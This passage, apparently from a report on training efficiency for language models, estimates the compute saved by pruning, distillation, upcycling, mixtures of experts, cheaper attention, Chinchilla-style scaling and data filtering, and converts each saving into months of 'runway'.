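Muralidharan and colleagues started with Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion parameters. They ran 1,024 samples of text through it and measured how strongly its internal units responded, which needs no backward calculation. They then removed the units with the weakest responses and distilled the full model into what remained. After only 1.8 billion tokens of distillation, a version pruned to about 8 billion parameters had a loss of 2.05, against 3.95 for a similar model that started from random parameters. Making every layer narrower worked better than removing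 whole layers, but only after retraining.

The final models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, were each trained on 94 billion tokens. Nvidia's earlier 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.8 trillion, 40 times as many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the pruned 8-billion model scored 63.8% and the earlier one 54.7%. But the earlier model belonged to a previous generation, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

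A test at equal compute gives cleaner evidence, though the runs were short. Distilling a pruned 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took as much compute as training a model of the same size from scratch on 150 billion, because the teacher adds to the compute used per token. The pruned and distilled model scored 37.8% on MMLU. The model trained from scratch scored 24.4%, no better than guessing among four answers, and reached only 26.2% with 400 billion tokens. The compute-equivalent gain on this test was therefore above 2.7. Pruning without distillation also left the score at chance level. Pruning in two steps, from 15 to 8 to 4 billion parameters, raised the score to 42.5%.

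Compute falls by less than the fortyfold saving in tokens, because the teacher must also run on each token. If a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step, Nvidia's figures imply that running the teacher raises the compute per token to 1.6 times that of ordinary training for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.2 times for the 4-billion one. This reduces the savings to about 25-fold and 18-fold. For the whole family of three models, Muralidharan and colleagues calculate a saving of only 1.8×, because the 15-billion model must still be trained in full. Even if the two smaller models took no compute, the saving would be 1.84×.

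The method also works on other developers' models, with some extra training. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied it to Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B without access to the data used to train them. The unadjusted models were poor teachers on the researchers' own data, so the researchers first fine-tuned each one on about 100 billion tokens. They then cut Mistral NeMo to 8 billion parameters, using 380 billion tokens, and Llama to 4 billion, using 94 billion.

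The pruned Mistral model scored 69.5% on MMLU, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens and scored 65.3%. The token counts suggest that the pruned model took a fortieth of Llama's compute, but the fraction is about a twentieth when the teacher's adjustment and forward passes are included. Neither figure includes the compute Mistral used to train the original model. The pruned Llama model, with half the parameters of its original, was less capable than that original and scored 60.5%. *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, a 2026 paper, applies the same recipe to a Polish language model.

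### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling converts a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, into a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel parts. The developer copies the feed-forward block in each layer, the part that processes each token separately, to make several identical experts. The developer also adds a router, which is trained to select the experts for each token. In the standard method, the converted model starts with the same loss as the dense one because every copy gives the same output. The extra parameters are useful only if further training makes the copies different.

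*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) found that this worked well for language and image models. After further training on about half the original compute, the upcycled models clearly beat the dense ones. They also beat mixtures of experts trained from scratch on the whole original budget. *OLMoE* (2024) gives an example of what this implies. If a dense model has trained on 2 trillion tokens and its upcycled version on another 400 billion, a mixture of experts trained from scratch would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match the upcycled one. That is a sixfold gain for someone who already has the dense model.

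The OLMoE team's own experiment was much less favourable. They upcycled a dense 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, giving it eight experts, of which each token used two. A mixture of experts with the same design, trained from scratch, caught up after 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the dense model had trained on, and was ahead at about 600 billion. The team suspected that the long-trained parameters left little room for the experts to specialise. The upcycled model also had to keep some of the old model's settings that made training unstable.

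Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) tried to explain such conflicting results in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and converted them into mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion total parameters, using up to a few hundred billion tokens for training. The loss followed a formula of the same form as Liew and Kato's for a second stage of training, with the same trade-off, in which a lower starting loss came with slower progress.

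Liew and colleagues also calculated a break-even point when the dense and upcycled stages use equal numbers of tokens. It is about 4 billion tokens per stage for a 1-billion-parameter base with eight experts. For a base a tenth of that size, their formula gives about 25 billion. Above the break-even point, a mixture of experts trained from scratch on one stage's tokens does better, so starting from the dense model has no benefit. A base with a much longer first stage, like OLMoE's, can keep its lead for longer. If no dense model exists yet, they advise training the intended model directly.

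Work from 2026 fits this pattern. *Marco-MoE* (2026) reports that upcycling significantly sped up the training of a model with 17 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them active, over 100 billion tokens, well short of the point where OLMoE's from-scratch model caught up. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a large new run whose developers rejected upcycling because they knew the final architecture in advance and any dense stage would have used up part of the same budget. *SPRI* (2026) found that in very short runs with little data, all the earlier upcycling methods it tested did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. Upcycling makes most sense for a developer who already has a dense model and enough data to make the experts differ, but not enough compute for a long run.

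### Growing a model during training

A developer can also train a small model first and enlarge it partway through the run. Layer stacking, for example, puts a copy of the trained layers on top of the originals, turning a 12-layer network into a 24-layer one. The early tokens take less compute because they pass through the smaller network. If half the tokens pass through a model half the size, the run takes a quarter less compute. That is a gain of 1.33× if the grown model ends up as good as one trained at full size throughout. *EMO* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models by adding experts in stages.

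A grown model may not be as good as a model of the same size trained from scratch, and Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *KITE* that researchers generally expect it to be worse. Their method, developed at the Chinese company StepFun, is meant to compensate by changing what the new layers do. As a transformer processes text, its layers store vectors called keys and values for each token, which the model uses to look up earlier context when it processes later tokens. KITE adds a second stack of layers that reads the keys and values of the first stack and stores none of its own. Processing a long prompt therefore takes hardly more computation than before the expansion.

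Hu and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 34 billion parameters on 168 billion tokens. They then expanded it to 67 billion, copying the trained layers into the second stack, and continued for another 223 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained two conventional models of 47 and 63 billion parameters with the same total compute, about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP:

| Model | Training tokens | Training loss | MMLU |
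|---|---|---|---|
| 47 billion, from scratch | 443 billion | 1.6006 | 58.4% |
| 63 billion, from scratch | 335 billion | 1.5921 | 59.4% |
| 67 billion, grown with KITE | 391 billion | 1.5900 | 60.5% |

The grown model also scored highest on the other six tests. Hu and colleagues estimate that it would cost 6.7% less to run than the 47-billion model and 32% less than the 63-billion one when prompts account for most of the cost. But its loss was barely lower than the 63-billion model's, and on scientific papers outside the training data the two were almost equal (1.4421 against 1.4424). The experiment also changed the architecture and the training route together. It didn't include a model of the new design trained at full size from the start, so it can't show how much growth itself contributed.

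Based on operation counts, running all 391 billion tokens through the full 67-billion-parameter model would have taken roughly 1.23 times as much compute as growing the model did. That ratio is the gain from growth if the grown model is as good as one trained at full size from the start, and the gain is smaller if it is worse.

### What the savings are worth in months

The runway formula converts these gains as follows. The first two rows apply only to someone who already has the trained model.

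| Case | Gain | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and distilling one extra 8-billion model | 25 | 24 months | 42 months |
| Upcycling, favourable case with a short second stage | 6 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Pruning to complete a family of three models | 1.8 | 4.4 months | 7.7 months |
| Growing a model during training, as in KITE | up to 1.23 | up to 1.5 months | up to 2.7 months |

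Upcycling saves no compute once a model trained from scratch has caught up. Distillation saves none either when the total includes training a teacher for just one student.

As with fine-tuning, the large gains mostly help developers who are catching up, and pruning usually gives them a smaller, somewhat weaker version of the original model. Epoch AI's newsletter likewise points out that distillation doesn't let a training run on the scale of the largest so far surpass the abilities of existing models.

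A frontier developer can put the compute saved on a model family toward its next large model, but only if it would otherwise have trained the smaller models from scratch. Growth is the only method here that directly reduces the compute needed to train the largest model, and its estimated gain is worth less than three months. Smaller models may help more by needing less compute to run. Busbridge and colleagues note that running a language model typically takes significantly more compute than pretraining it, so a good distilled model could free many chips for training.

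## Choosing the architecture and the balance of size and data

When no existing model is suitable, a developer has to train a new one and must first decide how large to make it. For a given amount of compute, the 6 × N × D rule fixes only the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, as in the earlier examples, takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and so does training one with 40 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens.

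### Splitting the budget between parameters and tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) gave the first widely used answer to how compute should be divided between model size and data. It found that as compute C grows, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, so most extra compute should go into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and tokens should each grow as about C^0.5. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they built to test it.

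Suppose a developer has a well-balanced model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and now has a hundred times the compute, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
| Chinchilla | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss under any split:

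L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited training text. In 2024, Epoch AI found problems with the original fit and re-estimated the constants as A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the reducible loss is 0.337 under Kaplan's rule and 0.314 under Chinchilla's. The Chinchilla split could reach Kaplan's loss with two thirds of the budget, a gain of about 1.5×, and the gain grows with the budget. In DeepMind's own, larger test, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) scored 67.5% on MMLU, while Gopher, an earlier model that took about as much compute (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), scored 60%.

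Why was the first rule wrong? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan's team had read off the losses of short runs partway through long ones, before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result in 2024 and found that this mattered little. They traced the error to three other causes:

- Kaplan's team left out the compute of the final layer, which is a large share of a small model's work.
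- The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, was too long for short runs.
- The optimiser settings did not suit small models.

Together, these made the best model for a small compute budget look smaller than it was, so the best size seemed to grow more steeply with compute than it does.

The Chinchilla ratio has held up on other data. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group fitted the same relationship in *Towards Greater Leverage*. For 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas imply about 10 billion parameters and 196 billion tokens, although the training runs used for this fit went only up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

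### Training past the Chinchilla point

The Chinchilla rule minimises the compute for the training run alone. Afterwards, each token that the model reads or writes takes about 2 × N FLOP. If people use the model for T tokens, the total is

C_total ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

By the loss formula above, a model with 5 billion parameters needs about 500 billion tokens of training text to match one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter more, but running it takes half as much compute per token. After about 300 billion tokens of use, only one and a half times the larger model's training text, the smaller model has used less compute in total. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train a smaller model on more data to reduce total compute.

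*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. It trained V4-Flash, which has 13 billion, on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per active parameter. The architecture explains part of the difference, because both models are mixtures of experts, which do best with more text per active parameter than dense models. But for a mixture of experts trained with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the fit by Tian and colleagues gives 5.7 billion active parameters and 353 billion tokens, or about 62 per active parameter. V4-Pro's ratio is about ten times that.

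### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts replaces each layer's feed-forward block with many smaller ones. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The router, a small matrix, multiplies the token's vector and produces a score for every expert.
2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each selected expert processes the vector.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Many designs also add the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

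Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384 experts, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters, which determine how much memory it needs, and 32 billion active parameters, which determine how much compute it needs. Training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would have taken 32 times as much.

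Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, since the router learns its choices along with everything else. This can go wrong early on. An expert that happens to receive more tokens improves faster, gets higher scores and attracts still more tokens, while others hardly train at all. Uneven loads also waste time, because the experts sit on different chips and the layer can't finish before the busiest one does. Researchers measure the imbalance as

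MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert ÷ average load) − 1

In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each training step covers 9.4 million tokens, and each token goes to 6 of 256 experts. With perfect balance, each expert would get about 221,000 tokens. At a MaxVio of 0.5, the busiest expert would get 50% more, or 332,000, and if each expert had its own chip, the average chip would be idle a third of the time.

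The traditional remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which also pulls the router away from its best choices. DeepSeek-V3 and V4 instead adjust each expert's score before selection so that overused experts are less likely to be chosen. V4 keeps a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Kimi (2026) describes a method for Kimi K3 that calculates the allocation directly from the spread of the scores, leaving one fewer setting to tune.

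### How much compute the experts save

To measure the saving, Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first kept the compute per token fixed and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling up to the sparsest design, in which each token used 0.8% of the experts. They then varied the size of the experts. Shrinking the experts lowered the loss until they were about a sixth as wide as the model's vectors, and shrinking them further raised it. When the router balanced the load poorly, larger experts worked best.

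With experts of the best size, their fitted formula reduces to approximately

gain ≈ (R + 0.0163)^(−s), where s = 0.0761 × log₁₀(C) − 1.025

When each token uses 3.1% of the experts, the gain over a dense model is 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2 at 10²² FLOP. This gain depends on scale, as does the transformer's gain over the LSTM. The formula gives a gain of 11.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP, but that is far more compute than any run in the study used.

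The researchers checked the prediction with a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture used about a seventh of the compute, yet their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and it averaged 45.5 on a broad set of tests against the dense model's 44.0. Scores on some individual tests differed more, with the mixture trailing 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and leading by 16 points on one coding test.

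The comparison also depends on the choice of dense model. The dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, well past the Chinchilla point. By the loss formula, a larger dense model trained on less text could have matched it with about a third less compute. The mixture was even further past its own best ratio, so correcting for both could raise or lower the mixture's measured advantage. An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) found that the advantage of mixtures shrank as models grew. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's fixed amount of training text, which left the mixtures undertrained.

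Reports on released models give less clear evidence, because developers change many things at once. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that combined changes to the architecture, data and training recipe gave K3 about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and in effect uses 16 of 896 experts. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the smaller share of active experts accounts for only about a 1.1-fold gain, so most of the improvement must come from other changes.

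V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. Training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, a quarter less than the original DeepSeek-V3, on which V3.2 is based.

The largest reported saving comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares a new model with 6 billion active parameters to a predecessor with 17 billion. The new model leads on eight of fourteen tests and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others. It took about a ninth of the training compute, because it has a third of the active parameters and trained on a third of the tokens. The team also changed the optimiser, so we can't credit the ninefold saving to architecture alone.

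### The price in memory and communication

A mixture of experts saves compute by using more memory. Tian and colleagues' mixture took a seventh of the dense model's compute but had 2.9 times as many parameters to store. Kimi K3's parameters alone fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and Kimi recommends running the model on at least 64 connected chips. Training takes much more memory than that.

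The chips also have to exchange data in every layer. If a token's vector has 7,000 numbers of two bytes each, sending it to eight experts on other chips and collecting the results moves about 224 kilobytes. Over 60 layers, that comes to 13 megabytes per token, not counting the backward calculation. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that makes these transfers while the chips are calculating, and Moonshot arranged K3's training so that every chip gets an equal load.

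Tian and colleagues count only FLOP, so the gain in chip time will be less than sevenfold wherever the transfers cause delays. A developer with a few chips and a slow network may do better with a dense model.

Some parameters can be stored in cheaper memory. The Qwen team added 51 billion parameters in lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The tables stay in the host computer's ordinary memory and add almost no computation. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but test scores levelled off. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in a similar component, alongside 552 billion in the main network.

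### Cheaper attention

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work for a text of n tokens grows with n². In a typical dense transformer with vectors of d numbers, these comparisons add roughly n/(12d) times the compute that the parameters require. With d = 4,096, this is 8% of that compute for texts of 4,096 tokens and 21 times that compute for texts of a million tokens. If most training uses short texts, even eliminating the comparisons would therefore reduce total compute by a factor of only about 1.08. The comparisons take a larger share of compute in a mixture of experts, where fewer parameters are active, but the large savings come from long texts.

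There are several ways to avoid the full comparison. With sliding-window attention, each token looks only at a fixed number of recent ones. Sparse attention uses a quick scoring step to pick out the earlier tokens worth a full comparison. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a table S of fixed size, so every token takes the same amount of work. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen's model, updates the table as follows:

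S_new = α S + β k (v − α Sᵀk)ᵀ

Here k is the new token's key and v is the value to store under it. The factor α fades the old contents. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the table already holds under that key, and β sets how much of this difference to write. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) works the same way but has a separate fading rate for each channel of the key.

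A table of fixed size can't keep every detail, so most large models combine layers that use such a table with layers of full attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 has 69 layers of the first kind, called KDA, and 24 layers of full attention. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaces those 24 with sparse attention.

In a controlled comparison, the Qwen team trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention averaged 49.9% on nine tests. A hybrid with sliding-window attention in three of every four layers averaged 51.2%, and one with Gated DeltaNet in those layers averaged 53.8%. Both hybrids use less compute than full attention and scored higher on average, although full attention beat the DeltaNet hybrid on one of the coding tests.

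*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared designs with matched parameter counts from 47 million to 1.7 billion. KDA had a slightly lower loss than the transformer at every size. At about 340 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, the validation loss was 2.86 for KDA, 2.89 for the transformer and 2.91 for Gated DeltaNet. If loss falls with compute as in the Chinchilla formula, the transformer would need roughly 1.2 times as much compute to match KDA's loss.

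Their own design, Complex KDA, lets the table's contents rotate as well as fade. This helps with tasks like the shell game, where a player must follow hidden objects through a series of swaps. With a single layer, Complex KDA kept track over much longer sequences than ordinary KDA. At 1.3 billion parameters, it made almost no difference for language, with averages of 54.06% and 54.09%.

The hybrids did much better at finding facts in documents. On one such test, ordinary KDA scored 30% without any full-attention layers and 65% with full attention in every fourth layer.

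Sparse attention mainly reduces the compute and memory needed to run models. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token that V3.2 needs, and a tenth of the memory for keys and values. The Qwen team switched to sparse attention only in the last 200 billion tokens of training. The switch left the loss almost unchanged and made attention up to 7.6 times faster at a million tokens, but the speedup appeared only for texts of 64,000 tokens or more.

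Better connections between layers may also improve training. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. K3's Attention Residuals let each layer give more weight to some of those outputs than to others. When the Qwen team tested this idea in a 28-layer model, the loss fell from 1.789 to 1.762. Qwen's own method, which carries four parallel vectors between layers instead of one, gave the same loss. DeepSeek-V4 uses a related design.

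These tests also showed that loss alone can understate a gain. One refinement of the four-vector design lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average test score by two points.

### What the choices are worth in months

The runway formula gives the following values. The rows overlap, so their gains don't multiply.

| Change | Gain | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
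| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.5 | 3 months | 5 months | Long adopted |
| Dense model to mixture of experts, at about 10²² FLOP | 7 | 15 months | 25 months | Widely adopted |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, all changes together | 2.5 | 7 months | 12 months | Adopted by Moonshot in 2026 |
| Transformer to KDA, rough estimate | 1.2 | 1.4 months | 2.4 months | Partly adopted |
| Even smaller share of active experts than in K3 | up to 1.6 | up to 3.5 months | up to 6 months | Still open |

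The first two gains are already part of the trend, so they add no extra time. A developer that still trains dense models could get most of the sevenfold gain if it has the memory and network for it. K3's 2.5× gain came a year after K2, so at least part of it is the usual yearly improvement.

The last row assumes an unlimited number of experts at 10²² FLOP. The formula allows a somewhat larger gain for bigger runs, but each further increase in the number of experts needs more memory for a smaller saving.

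## Choosing and reusing the training data

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D counts every token alike, so training on a page of spam takes as much compute as training on a page of a physics textbook. If a model learns more from each token, it can reach the same performance with a smaller D. Developers improve their training data by removing duplicates, filtering out poor pages, choosing a mix of sources, and rewriting or generating text. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates back to 2007.

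### From web pages to a training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented a complete pipeline. Working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages:

1. They extracted the main text from each page's code, because Common Crawl's own text files contain too many menus and other boilerplate.
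2. They dropped adult sites, very repetitive pages and pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
3. They removed near-duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion.
4. They applied simple rules, such as deleting pages where at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation. The remaining 15 trillion tokens are the FineWeb dataset.
5. They had the language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. They ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages with a score of at least 3, or 1.3 trillion tokens.

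To find near-duplicates, the team used a technique called MinHash. Each of 112 functions turns a page's five-word sequences into a single number. Of all the sequences in two pages, let s be the share that appears in both. Any one function then gives the two pages the same number with probability s. The software sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats the pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

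P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share half their sequences count as duplicates about 5% of the time. This rises to 77% for pages that share three quarters of their sequences and to over 99.9% for pages that share nine tenths.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve the training data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them scored hardly better than models trained without any deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the deleted text, with more advertising and lists of keywords. The researchers suspect that the benefit of deduplication comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with only a few copies can do harm.

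"The FineWeb Datasets" tested the educational filter by training identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, so the filter cut the training compute needed to match the unfiltered result on that test about ninefold, from 3.6 × 10²¹ to 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so this saving was measured at a modest level of performance.

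The filter takes compute too. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 175 hours for every 38 billion tokens kept. Training the small model on those tokens would take about 270 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Including the filter's compute reduces the gain from 9 to about 5.6. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the filter would add only about a tenth to the compute needed to train on the same tokens. Anyone can now download the finished dataset instead of running the filter again.

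### Comparing filters and mixing sources

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a contest in which only the data may change. Participants select text from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and train a model with a fixed recipe. The organisers first compared filters themselves, using models with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens. On their average of 22 tasks, 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score:

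| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Rules, then pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Rules, then pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Rules, then pages with a low loss under a small language model | 29.0 |
| Rules, then a word-based classifier | 30.2 |

The winning classifier uses only words and pairs of words. The examples of good text used to train it mattered more than its design. When those examples were instruction-style answers and popular explanations from the forum Reddit, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the selected pages scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the best 20% of pages instead of the best 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

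The organisers called the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion of its tokens scored 38.3% on MMLU, while the same model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, already a strong dataset, scored 37.3%. DCLM-Baseline therefore reduced the compute needed to reach FineWeb-Edu's score by more than a factor of 2. Li, Fang and colleagues also report that their model performed similarly to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, but the two models differ in more than their data.

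Developers can find good datasets using little compute by testing them on small models. Across ten datasets, the scores of 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, though the small runs took less than 1% of the compute.

Adding respected sources does not always help. When a third of the training text came from Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, scores rose by 1.4 points for a lightly filtered web dataset but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Mixing two filtered datasets can work better. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on common-sense tests. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept most of each dataset's advantage.

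Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages as denser prose or as questions and answers. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites a finding that models train 7.7 times faster on BeyondWeb, a dataset that uses such rewriting, than on raw web data. Filtering alone might achieve much of that speedup, because raw data is an easy baseline to beat. Rewriting also uses compute. If the rewriting model and the model in training both have N parameters, reading one token and writing another takes about 4 × N FLOP, two thirds as much as training on the new token once. If the rewriting model is the stronger of the two, part of the gain comes from distillation.

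### When text runs out before compute

Strict filters leave little text. The filtered datasets FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline contain 1.3 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained with 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest training compute estimated so far, would need about 56 trillion.

The simplest remedy is to use the text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text, in runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. With more repetition, the value of extra compute eventually decays to zero, they write in the 2025 version. In a balanced run, parameters grow in step with tokens, so four times the tokens can absorb 16 times the compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, that postpones the shortage of text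 by about 21 months.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) investigated how far unlimited compute can make up for a shortage of training text. They used only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, fitting the training text at the expense of performance on new text. They countered this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The largest models needed weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, a technique called ensembling.

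| Method | Loss | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text and larger models | 3.75 | none |
| With strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| With ensembling as well | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models and infinitely many of them. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. If each model made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, the five took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With unlimited text, that much compute would have trained a balanced model on 21 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as the ensemble had.

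A smaller model can keep some of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model the size of one member on a mixture of real and generated text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even a single model could generate text that improved a new model of the same size. Earlier studies had found that training on generated text can make models worse, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by mixing in real text.

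Using extra compute to make up for scarce data doesn't help a developer who is short of compute. It matters to forecasts because Kim and colleagues put annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. While that continues, developers will spend part of their new compute to make up for missing text, and progress per FLOP will slow. If compute stops growing, the amount of text that a balanced run needs will stop growing too.

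A developer with plenty of compute can also filter less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Adding pages with their words in random order even helped large models, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

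Filtering therefore helps less as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on a moderately filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times the compute of the largest run so far. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the estimate could be far off. They expect filtering to remain important until a developer gets near that threshold.

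### Text that resembles the test

A filter can raise a benchmark score by selecting text similar to the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's largest gains were on school-style questions. When Penedo and colleagues measured loss on text from many sources, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but generally worse on ordinary web pages and social media. The filter cut the compute needed on MMLU ninefold, but it might not help a developer building a model to understand forum posts.

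DCLM's classifier may have a similar bias because it learned from questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way and suggested that it had learned to give lower scores to text in other formats, such as news articles. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) describes a method that selects data specifically for a set of test tasks. Unsurprisingly, the method beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier on those tasks.

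Training data can resemble a benchmark in subject or style without containing the test questions themselves, which is called contamination. Li, Fang and colleagues checked DCLM for contamination by deleting passages that matched MMLU questions and answers, then retraining. The MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so copied questions probably don't explain DCLM's results. This test doesn't rule out an effect from text that only resembles the benchmark. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without reducing the loss on high-quality text.

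### How much progress comes from data

Forecasters often call any progress they can't attribute to compute "algorithmic". Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this progress comes from better data. He points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Developers also spend heavily on expert-written examples and on text that targets the skills they measure. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and proposes settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data.

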